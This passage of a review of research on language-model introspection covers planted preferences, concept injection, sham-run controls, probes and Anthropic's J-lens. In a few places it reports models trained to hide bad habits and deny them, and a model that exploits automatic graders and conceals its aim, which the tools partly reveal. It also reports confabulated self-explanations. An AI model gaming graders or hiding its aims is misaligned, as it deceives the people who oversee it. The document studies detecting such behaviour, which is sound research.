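Here **d** is the list for the decision and **r** is the list for the report. If three parts contribute 4, 1 and 0 to the decision and 3, 2 and 0 to the report, the similarity is 14 ÷ (√17 × √13), or about 0.94. If they contribute 0, 1 and 4 to the report instead, the similarity is 1 ÷ 17, or about 0.06.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the adapters with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. Layer 38 mattered most for reports in both groups. For choices, layer 38 mattered most in the accurate group and layer 49 in the inaccurate group. Switching parts of the adapters on and off supported these estimates. When the researchers turned on only the parts that mattered most for one task, the accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of their effect on the other task.

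These results suggest that the accurate reports came from the same stored preferences as the choices, as introspection requires. But all the accurate adapters were on one checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones on another, so any other difference between the checkpoints could have contributed to the gap. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing characters within the early checkpoint, which reported on some better than others. Similarity was only slightly higher for the characters it reported on well, with a correlation of 0.20 and an uncertainty range that almost reached zero.

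The measure also can't yet show whether any particular report can be trusted, because the two groups' scores overlap. As Atkinson and colleagues point out, an adapter with accurate reports and a low score might be confabulating and getting the answers right by luck. But people can apply the measure without understanding the report, so it might eventually help with claims that nobody can check directly.

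### Models that reported the opposite

The smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well, but their reports never became accurate. In the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, the reports ended up clearly negatively correlated with the choices. Such a model might avoid noisy hotels but tend to report that it likes noise.

A model with no access to its preferences should produce reports unrelated to them, so a negative correlation means that some information about the true preferences must be reaching the reports with its sign reversed. An engineer who knew this could recover some of that information by flipping the signs, but anyone who trusted the reports as given would get a worse picture than random numbers would provide. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that storage in late layers is responsible, since training later layers also made the 14-billion-weight model's reports negatively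 correlated, but they have no explanation for why the sign reverses.

Language models fail in a different way when asked about grammar, and this failure is closer to the traditional examples of tacit knowledge. Linguists often ask people whether a sentence sounds right and take the answers as evidence of rules the speakers can't state. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested whether this method works for language models. They measured which of two sentences, differing in one grammatical detail, a model gave the higher probability, and then asked the model which was better English.

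The 21 models they tested, with between 1.5 and 405 billion weights, usually got the grammar right by both methods, but the two methods often went wrong on different sentences. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only about 0.25. For example, if both methods were right 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance, and a score of 0.25 would raise this to 86.5%. The models therefore seem to use partly different knowledge to answer questions about grammar than to produce sentences.

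Song, Mahowald and Hu tested for introspection by comparing each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of other models. A model's answers fitted its own probabilities no better than expected from how similar models are in general. Some of the other models had been trained in the same way from a different random start, and the model's answers predicted their probabilities about as well as its own.

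Nobody had trained these models to report on their grammar, and Song, Mahowald and Hu asked them to answer "1" or "2" immediately. The experiments with planted preferences show that the lack of such training and the demand for an immediate answer can both matter. But a model with hundreds of billions of weights was trained on far more grammatical sentences than any model was on examples about Gregor Samsa's washing machines, and that alone did not make its answers track its own probabilities.

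### Training a model to explain itself

When models don't report accurately by themselves, researchers can train them to. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions that the researchers could answer by experiment. In one task, the model answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". A trained copy of the model had to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what. In another, the researchers replaced some activations from a sentence about Paris with those from a sentence about Rome, and the copy had to predict the effect on the answer.

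| Who explained the model Qwen3-8B | Fully correct about the hint | Fully correct about the replaced activations |
|---|---|---|
| A trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83% | 64% |
| A trained Llama-3.1-8B, a different model | 58% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 9% | 5% |

Without training, the model was almost useless at explaining itself, which counts against any claim that language models naturally know how they reach their answers. With training, it did better than the outsider. However, training changed the weights of the copy that gives the explanations, so it is no longer quite the same as the unchanged original it explains.

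A third task suggests why the copy had an advantage. The explainers described what kinds of text activated particular patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B. Its own trained copy scored 76 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B scored 70, but two close relatives of the target, an older version and one trained to follow instructions, each scored 77. Having similar internals helped in this task, and being the same model gave no further advantage. The relatives represent things in much the same way as the target, so they can interpret its activations nearly as easily as their own.

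Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to report on themselves on a larger scale. They took hundreds of copies of one Llama model and gave each a different habit, such as introducing errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single extra adapter to make every copy describe its own habit. Since all the copies share this adapter and receive the same questions, any consistent difference in their answers must come from the weights that hold the habits.

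The adapter also worked on models unlike those it was trained on. AuditBench is a collection of 56 models trained to have hidden bad habits and to deny them. An AI investigator that could use the adapter identified the habit in 59% of cases, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The adapter was also tested on an open copy of the model that had learned to exploit automatic graders and put chocolate into recipes. With it, the model admitted to exploiting 16 of the 52 supposed biases in the graders, up from 2 without it. One of the 16 was a bias the model had not been directly trained to exploit. The model never stated the aim that connected these exploits.

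Shenoy and colleagues think that the adapter mostly brings out an ability the models already have. In one Qwen3 model, just adding a fixed list of numbers at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions, which fits the idea that some learned knowledge is already close to being reportable. The adapter also leads models to report habits they don't have. When the researchers attached it to the original Llama model, many of the reported habits came from the adapter's training examples. They do not claim that the adapter produces introspection in the strict sense.

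### What the model knows that an outsider does not

Much of the disagreement over these experiments is about what introspection should mean. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a light definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped cause it. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe how it wrote the poem. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done, and they treat its account as an imitation of human writers.

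They accept another case as minimal introspection. A language model has a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each next word. When they set the temperature low and asked about it, Gemini replied that its responses had been consistent and unsurprising, and concluded that the temperature was low. It reached this answer from text that the setting had shaped.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply that this standard is too weak, because anyone can read the text. They require privileged access, meaning that a model must learn about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computing or less. In their experiments, models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as a human example of privileged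 access, because a person can tell that she is hungry without observing her own behaviour.

The lighter definition is enough for asking whether a network can state what it has learned. A cyclist who discovered how she balances by watching herself would still have learned it and could tell others. The stricter definition matters more for deciding whether to ask a model at all, since there is little reason to rely on the model's answer if an outsider can find the answer equally well. Temperature is also a poor test of knowledge stored in weights, because an operator sets it and the model does not learn it in training.

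The experiments with fictitious characters cannot establish privileged access in the stricter sense. Atkinson and colleagues calculated each model's true preferences from just 16 of its choices and scored its reports against the result. An outsider can make the same calculation, and no report can score higher than it does. The reports do show that the model can produce nearly the same answer without seeing any of its choices.

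The usual test of privileged access comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character, and compared them with other models trained to predict the same answers. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) made similar comparisons on several tasks without extra training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to judge how changes to a prompt would alter their own or each other's behaviour.

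| Source | What the models had to predict | Did they beat outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Simple features of their own short answers | Yes |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether hints or follow-up questions would sway them | No |
| Li and colleagues | The effect of removing a hint | Yes |
| Naphade and colleagues | Their own later words and decisions, among other things | Yes, on average |
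| *Would this change your answer?* | The effect of changing a prompt | No |

The results conflict, even between the two projects that studied hints. Some of the successes could arise because a model is more similar to itself than to any other model, and only Song, Mahowald and Hu systematically corrected for this. Others could come from self-simulation, in which a model silently works out the start of its answer and reports on that. That would fit Binder and colleagues' finding that models often failed when the answer they had to predict was long. Overall, there is reasonable evidence that models sometimes have an advantage in predicting themselves, but the advantage is inconsistent and often depends on training.

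### Five preferences and a face

Choosing a hotel for a fictional character uses the same arithmetic as telling Anna from Ben. If a recogniser relied on five measurements with ordinary names, stating its rule would be much like stating Gregor Samsa's preferences. The 32-billion-weight model's reports suggest that a network could state such a rule.

But the researchers made the preferences unusually easy to put into words. Their question names the five features and supplies the scale, so the model only has to fill in five numbers. Recognition doesn't come with such a list. The measurements that Chang and Tsao used to redraw faces are hard to name, and the chick sexer Heimer Carlson needed help to describe what he was looking at. In both cases, a large part of the work was finding out what to measure, which the experiments with characters leave out.

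The models also receive the hotels as text, with the noise already in decibels and the room size in square feet, whereas a person looking at a face has to extract the measurements as well as weigh them. Atkinson and colleagues leave open whether their results extend beyond simple preferences of this kind. Treutlein and colleagues' models had difficulty with mixtures of functions, which suggests that reports may get worse as the learned rule becomes more complicated.

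A closer test would use a model that takes images as input. Researchers could fine-tune it to tell apart two invented kinds of bird that differ in a subtle combination of shapes, without naming the difference, and then ask it how it does so. They could give its description to people who had never seen the birds and measure how well they sorted new pictures, as Biederman and Shiffrar did with chicks. If the novices failed, the researchers could examine the model's internals to check whether it had described its rule wrongly, or correctly but in words that people couldn't use.

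## Language models asked about the computation they are running

Researchers can check a model's description of its own method only if they know the method. Nobody can yet describe the method for recognising birds or faces, but researchers have worked out much of how one language model adds two-digit numbers.

### Carrying the one

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from "36+59" to 95. They built a stand-in network that roughly reproduces the model's activations out of 30 million features. Many of these respond to something a person can name, such as a number that ends in 9. By following which features influenced which others, the researchers found two routes to the answer, running side by side:

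- One route estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
- The other route works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5.

Neither route is enough alone, but together they settle the answer, because 95 is the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the model within this longer conversation and found the same two routes, so it had not switched to the school method. The reply is partly true, because the model does rely on a memorised fact about 6 and 9, but the routes the researchers found involve no carrying.

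Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a separate process that shapes its internal circuits. Its explanation may therefore not match how it adds. On this view, Haiku's reply is a plausible general description of addition, much like the common beliefs that Nisbett and Wilson thought people use to explain their choices.

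The researchers estimate that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to publish successes. But they tested the last-digit route with an intervention. The feature for 6 and 9 also activates when Haiku completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998 instead. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark also found an unfamiliar method in three other models. Those models represent numbers as points on a helix and appear to add by combining helices, rather like the small network that learned clock arithmetic.

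Haiku's reply justifies its answer well, but it is mostly confabulation as a report of what happened inside the model. A single exchange can't show how often such explanations are false.

### Planting a thought

Tracing a computation takes a lot of work and can miss things. An alternative is to put a known state into the model and ask whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this concept injection. It works like this:

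1. Researchers ask a model to tell them about a word, such as "bread", and record its activations at one layer just before it replies. They subtract the average activations for many other words. The difference is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the concept of bread.
2. They tell the model that they can inject thoughts into it and that they will do so in some trials. Then they ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
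3. While the model reads the question and answers, they add the vector to its residual stream: new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector.
4. They also run trials without adding anything, to count false alarms.

Suppose a layer had only three activations, which were 4, 1 and 2 for the word "bread" and averaged 1, 1 and 3 for other words. The bread vector would be the difference, 3, 0 and −1. At a strength of 2, the researchers would add 6, 0 and −2 to the layer's activations.

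Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that has already mentioned the concept could detect it from its own words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. The public Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials with no injected concept.

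In one failure, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Weak injections often had no visible effect, while very strong ones produced garbled text or made the model talk only about the injected concept.

Among the other Claude models, more capable ones did not consistently do better. Models with only their initial training on text did no better in injection trials than their false alarms would predict. Versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests sometimes did better than the public versions, but some often reported thoughts that nobody had injected. Later training therefore seems to affect whether a model reports an injection.

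Lindsey tested whether injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and the number of yes answers did not rise. He also tested whether the model might claim to detect a thought only because doing so lets it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. In this test, the prompt invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

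Explaining the setup to the model made a large difference. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", in the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. When he injected the concept of bread before the word appeared, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. Injecting the concept afterwards had no similar effect. This suggests that the model's answer about its intent drew on its earlier activations.

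### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 54% of trials and Llama in 32%, not counting incoherent answers. Neither model claimed to detect one in trials without an injection, of which there were 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But they named the right concept no more than about 14% of the time at any layer.

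When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, as "toast" is to "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd and identify the concept by other means. Their evidence is that mentioning the concept earlier in the conversation helped the models identify it much more than it helped them detect that a concept had been injected.

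Their controls also showed that Qwen often said yes indiscriminately. At many layers, injection made it say yes about as often when they asked whether *another* model had received a thought as when they asked about Qwen itself. Even at one of the better layers, it claimed 29% of the time to detect a feeling of having hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either of these at that layer, so indiscriminate agreement does not explain all of those reports, but the raw detection rates overstate how well Qwen detects injected thoughts.

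Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a broader objection. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone has altered my activations" and "something unusual is going on" are true in exactly the same trials, so a correct answer can't show which of them the model detected. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept but its activations were left unaltered. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had done well at telling injected trials from normal ones, also reported an injected thought in many of these trials. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

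This is strong evidence that these models do not recognise injection as such, but weaker evidence that they can't introspect, because a prompt about an obsession also changes the activations. A model that correctly noticed an unusual preoccupation with bread might be unable to identify what caused it. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine inner monitor could detect something without identifying its source.

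They also require more of introspection than a true report with the right cause. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large. The rule would often be right, and for the right reason, but in their view it would not represent the model's state *as* a state of the model. The printer that compares the eye and nose contributions is just as simple and would probably fail their test, although it counts as introspection under the definition used here. Lindsey also lists this kind of inner representation among his criteria and says he has only indirect evidence for it.

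Singh and colleagues found a more damaging problem in a different type of experiment. Li Ji-An and colleagues had labelled sentences according to a model's activations, shown the model some examples, and found that it could label new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the word embeddings, before any layer had processed them, and these classifiers did at least as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models were barely more accurate than if they had always chosen the more common label. The models could therefore have been judging the sentences rather than their own activations.

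### Ferrara's sham runs

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, published in August, combined several of these controls. He tested eight public models with between 0.5 and 15 billion weights on questions from twelve standard tests of subjects such as arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. He ran each question normally, then altered the model's activations, usually in the residual stream at layer 16, and asked the model whether its computation had changed. He compared its answers with three others:

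- In a sham run, he asks the same thing but alters nothing. A model that always says yes would look perfect without this comparison.
- In a random perturbation, he pushes the activations in a random direction. Ideally, he adjusts the push until it disturbs the model's next-word predictions as much as the chosen alteration does. A model that notices only general disruption will react to both.
- An unaltered copy of the model answers from the visible text alone, which shows how much an outsider could infer.

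To score the answers, he used a measure called AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher score for "something changed" than a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(altered > sham) + ½ P(altered = sham)

Suppose three altered runs score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and two sham runs score 0.5 and 0.3. Pairing each altered run with each sham run gives six pairs. The altered run scores higher in four, lower in one and the same in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 4.5 ÷ 6, or 0.75. Perfect detection gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. If the model can only answer yes or no, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between its rate of yes on altered runs and its rate on sham runs. A model that always says yes therefore scores 0.5.

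Ferrara made more than 78,000 measurements. His main result comes from 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which together gave an AUROC of about 0.5007. The models reported a change only 0.14 percentage points more often in altered runs than in sham runs. He also calculated that any advantage the experiment failed to detect would be below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. So for these two models and these alterations, the failure is not due to a small sample.

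There is much less evidence on the other models. The comparison of all eight had 508 usable pairs, including only 10 for the smallest model and 12 for one from DeepSeek. Ferrara's program could not read most of the DeepSeek model's answers. In further tests on three models, he altered other components and layers, and detection stayed at chance.

### What the probes found

The models' activations contained the information that their answers lacked. Ferrara trained a probe on 144 sets of activations from altered and sham runs and tested it on 48 more. It classified 95.8% of them correctly for Qwen and 75% for Mistral. Probes at later layers made no mistakes, so the information was still there shortly before the models answered.

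This comparison favours the probes, because they learned to recognise alterations from labelled examples, while the models had no practice. Ferrara therefore fine-tuned a copy of Qwen on 400 altered and 400 sham runs. In a new test of 100 altered and 100 sham runs, it answered correctly every time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a similar result from Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa, whose fine-tuned models detected up to 95.5% of injections of new concepts and named 71.2%, with no false alarms. The design of these networks evidently does not prevent them from reporting such changes. But fine-tuning might have created the ability instead of revealing it, and Ferrara's copy had learned to report one kind of alteration, in which random values replaced some of the activations.

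Without training, Qwen always said that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence averaged 0.62 in altered runs and 0.86 in sham runs. Used as a detector of alterations, the confidence scored an AUROC of 0.647. The alteration may simply have made the model less sure of any answer, but an overseer could still use the confidence to help detect it.

Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in larger models. In trials where the models denied detecting anything, activations in the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in trials without an intervention. Later layers then suppressed this signal. The signal did not appear when the models were asked unrelated questions whose answer was no.

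### Why the results disagree

The yes-or-no formula puts the experiments on roughly the same scale, but Lindsey's figure is not quite comparable because he also required the model to name the concept.

| Model | Yes in altered runs | Yes in untouched runs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | about 20% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer (Lederman and Mahowald) | 54% | 0% | 0.77 |
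| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer (Lederman and Mahowald) | 32% | 0% | 0.66 |
| Mistral-7B (Ferrara) | 94.9% | 89.5% | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Ferrara) | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to report (Ferrara) | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

Mistral's small advantage disappeared in Ferrara's larger sample, where it scored 0.501.

Size can explain at most part of the difference. Ferrara's largest model has about a sixteenth as many weights as Qwen3-235B, but Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B often did.

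The alterations also differed. Lindsey's vectors represented concepts, and he searched for the layer and strength that worked best. With random vectors, Opus 4.1 needed a much stronger injection and noticed only 9 out of 100. Ferrara did not inject a concept in his main tests, so the models had nothing to name. They may have failed because the alteration had no meaning for them, even though a probe could learn to recognise it.

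Ferrara's random perturbations suggest that the kind of alteration matters. One of the eight models, GLM-4-9B, reported a change in 6 of 90 runs with the chosen alteration and 4 of 88 sham runs, but in 38% of runs with a random perturbation. Its answers therefore varied, but it failed to detect the alteration Ferrara was testing for. Most of the other models also reported a change more often after a random perturbation than after the chosen alteration. Ferrara takes this as a reaction to general disturbance, which fits Singh and colleagues' explanation. However, he closely matched the strength of the two kinds of alteration in only one model, so some of the random perturbations may simply have been stronger.

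Differences in prompts may account for more of the disagreement. Lindsey told his models about injected thoughts and let them answer freely, while Ferrara's models had to fill in a short form. Lederman and Mahowald also found that their results depended heavily on wording. Ferrara mentions another possible cause. Injection can push a model towards answering yes, as *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found, and this would inflate detection rates unless the controls caught it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) removed the injected vector before the model began to answer, to keep it from directly influencing the reply, and according to Ferrara the effect remained.

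Because the studies differ in several ways at once, we can't tell how much each difference matters. Researchers could settle much of this by testing Ferrara's eight models with Lindsey's concepts and prompt, and the two largest public models with Ferrara's alterations and sham runs. The evidence so far suggests that some large models have a limited ability to notice that something is odd, and very little ability to say what it is.

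### Altered activations and learned weights

Ferrara's experiment shows that a network's answer can omit information that a simple probe can read from its internals. A wrong or empty self-report is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks the information. This supports checking a model's internals as well as asking it questions, at least for alterations of this kind.

This evidence shows much less about whether models can report what training stored in their weights. Concept injection and Ferrara's alterations change a model's activations for one run without changing its weights. Training did not produce the altered state or give the model any practice in describing such a state. A model might miss the alteration and still be able to report the preferences it had learned for Gregor Samsa, because that information could reach its answer by a different route.

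Success would not show that a model can state what it has learned, either. Suppose an engineer adds 10 to the recogniser's total for Anna, and a printer correctly reports that the total is unusually high. The printer has detected a change in an activation without reporting the weights, which are 3, −2 and 1. Similarly, a model can detect an injected thought about bread without explaining how it recognises bread.

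The addition case comes closer, because training stored both of Haiku's routes in its weights and the model described a different method. But that was one answer about one skill, from a model that nobody had trained to describe its own circuits. Training a model as Li and colleagues did, but on correct descriptions of how it adds, might improve its account of addition. To show that the model had learned to introspect rather than recite a better explanation, researchers would have to change how it adds and see whether its description changed too.

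## Which internal states a language model can put into words

Ferrara's alterations may have had no meaning within the models, but models also produce meaningful states of their own. When a model reads a Spanish passage, for example, its activations encode that the language is Spanish, whether or not anyone asks. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied how the states a model can report differ from those it only uses. They did most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

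### The Jacobian lens

A Jacobian is a table of slopes, in which each entry gives the change in one number for a small change in another. The researchers used such tables to build the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For every word in a model's vocabulary, it finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to write that word, either next or later in the text. It works like this:

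1. Researchers run the model on an ordinary text and choose a layer and a position in the text.
2. They calculate how a small change to each number in the residual stream there would alter the residual stream at the final layer, at that position and at every later one.
3. They average these slopes over many positions and a thousand texts, which gives one table, **J**, for each layer.
4. They combine **J** with the model's output weights, **W**, which convert the final layer's numbers into a score for every word.

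If **h** is the residual stream at the chosen layer, the scores are

word scores = **W** norm(**J** **h**)

where "norm" is a rescaling step that the model always applies before its output.

The table describes a hypothetical layer with only two activations and leaves out the rescaling. It shows how much the score for the word "Spanish" would rise in three texts for each unit added to an activation.

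| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First activation | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Second activation | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The direction for "Spanish" is then 1 and 2. If the activations are 3 and 1 while the model reads new text, "Spanish" scores (3 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 5. Ranking every word by its score gives a readable list.

Averaging reduces effects that occur only in particular texts, such as the −1 in the third one, and leaves a general tendency to lead towards a word. A word can therefore rank high when the model is not about to write it. For example, the researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" ranked high in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the question nor the answer, 8. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6.

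The verbaliser that turned activations into paragraphs was itself a language model, so it could invent details. The J-lens can't do this because it only multiplies numbers, but for the same reason it can't write sentences.

### How small the J-space is

A model's vocabulary contains more words than the residual stream has numbers, so adding together enough word directions could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as only the activations that a few word directions, usually 25 at most, can add up to. The J-space part of an activation is the closest match to it that so few directions can make. They chose a limit of about 25 because adding more word directions typically improved the match no more than adding random directions did.

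The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. For vectors representing single concepts, like the ones Lindsey had injected, its median share of the variance was only 6–7%. Variance depends on the square of length, so the J-space part is about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

To find out what this small part does, they asked the model to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the lens ranked "Soccer" high. They then swapped the chosen item for another, such as rugby, that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers. They tried the swap with the J-lens directions themselves, with the J-space part of each concept's vector, and with the rest of the vector.

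| What the researchers swapped | How often the new item reached the five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 88% |
| The J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The rest of the concept vectors | 5% |

Even the 5% depended on the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space values at their normal level, it fell to zero.

The researchers made all the swaps equally strong. This favours the J-space part of a concept's vector, because the rest of the vector is normally almost four times as long. But strength doesn't seem to explain the gap between the two parts. In a version of the concept-injection test, the rest of the vector produced few correct reports even at several times the strength.

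### Breaking lines without a number

Many text files have lines of roughly equal length, so a model that continues such a file has to judge where each line should end. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, point out that language models track the number of characters in a line because this helps them predict the next line break. Of the model's skills in these experiments, this one is the most like riding a bicycle, because the model uses the count without mentioning it, as a cyclist does with her lean when she steers.

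Gurnee and colleagues gave the model three tasks on each of eleven short passages with line breaks. They then repeated the tasks while replacing, in the J-space, every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. The table shows one passage.

| Task | Numbers in the J-space | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks the line at about the right column | Breaks it at the same place |
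| Give the length of the line | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that length | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

In the other passages, too, the model did nearly all the tasks correctly, but a count appeared in the J-space only when the question required one. The count appeared for the first-letter question even though the model never wrote a number.

The unchanged line break is weak evidence by itself, since swapping numbers that are absent from the J-space should have almost no effect. The count's absence from the J-space is better evidence. The lens is unlikely to have missed a count that was there, because it found the count in the same passage when the model needed to report it.

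Something similar happened with grammar. When asked for the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, the model chose "unacceptable", but "adjective" was not among the lens's top words. When asked which part of speech would come next, the model answered correctly, and "adjective" or a related word was among the lens's top words at three positions in the same passage. The model had the concept of an adjective, but the concept did not enter the J-space until the model was asked about it.

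Unlike the model, nearly all the cyclists Wilbur Wright questioned gave the wrong answer, in their case about their handlebars. But the model's correct answer of 46 does not establish introspection, because anyone who can see the line can count its characters. The model may have counted again to answer the question instead of reporting the count it uses for line breaks. Researchers could test this by altering the activations that control the line break and checking whether the reported number also changes. The existing experiment altered the reported number and left the line break alone.

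### A Spanish passage and a French answer

The researchers also gave the model eight passages without naming their language, and swapped that language for another in the J-space. The results for a Spanish passage with a swap to French were as follows.

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
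| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted in the passage | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all of these tasks, so the swap had something to act on even when the model was only continuing the passage. This makes the result stronger than the one for line breaks. The result also shows that a word's presence in the J-space doesn't prove that the model is using it for the task.

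The researchers made the swap only while the model processed the question, so the model still represented the passage as Spanish. This may be why it could continue the passage in Spanish without difficulty. But the unaltered passage was also available when the model had to name the language, and it still answered "French".

### Suppressing the J-space

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to write next, to disrupt its thinking more than its speech. The table shows the model's results on some of the fourteen tasks when they removed directions across the widest range of layers.

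| Almost unaffected | Worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model |
|---|---|
| Answering multiple-choice questions | Answering trivia questions without options |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable | Translating |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Summarising |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Writing a sonnet |
| Picking the odd one out | Answering two-step questions, such as the one about the spider |

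Performance on arithmetic word problems dropped much less when the model could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once. The researchers suggest that the written steps store some of what the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survive as automatic and those that need the J-space as flexible. This distinction fits the language swap well but is harder to apply here. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026), a summary for general readers, says that recalling simple facts mostly bypasses the J-space, but performance on trivia questions fell sharply. It also isn't obvious why translation should be less automatic than picking the odd one out. They accept that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that automatic processing could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on it. Under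 that definition, it would be circular to say that automatic tasks bypass the J-space.

Some verbal answers depend on the J-space more than others. The model could still say that a sentence was unacceptable or that a passage contained a foreign sentence, and both answers are reports of a sort.

Suppression also made the model's descriptions of its own experience more mechanical, though they stayed fluent. The same thing happened when it described a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years, so the effect may have more to do with writing style than with self-knowledge.

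### Able to report but silent

The J-lens can also pick up things a model has words for but leaves out of its answers. The researchers tested it on the model that had learned to exploit automatic graders, put chocolate into recipes and conceal why. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the lens's top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim.

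Training had therefore given the model something that affected its J-space on ordinary questions, in a form close to words, although the model did not mention it. But the words "reward" and "bias" do not state the aim, and someone who didn't already know about the graders might not guess what connected them to chocolate.

### What the lens can miss

The J-lens has one direction for each entry in the model's vocabulary, and most entries are single words or parts of words. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two separate words that the reader has to connect. The first shape measurement that Chang and Tsao used for faces has no one-word name, so the lens has no direction for it, but a sentence can describe it. A state can therefore lie outside the J-space and still be put into words. Gurnee and colleagues have begun to extend the lens to phrases.

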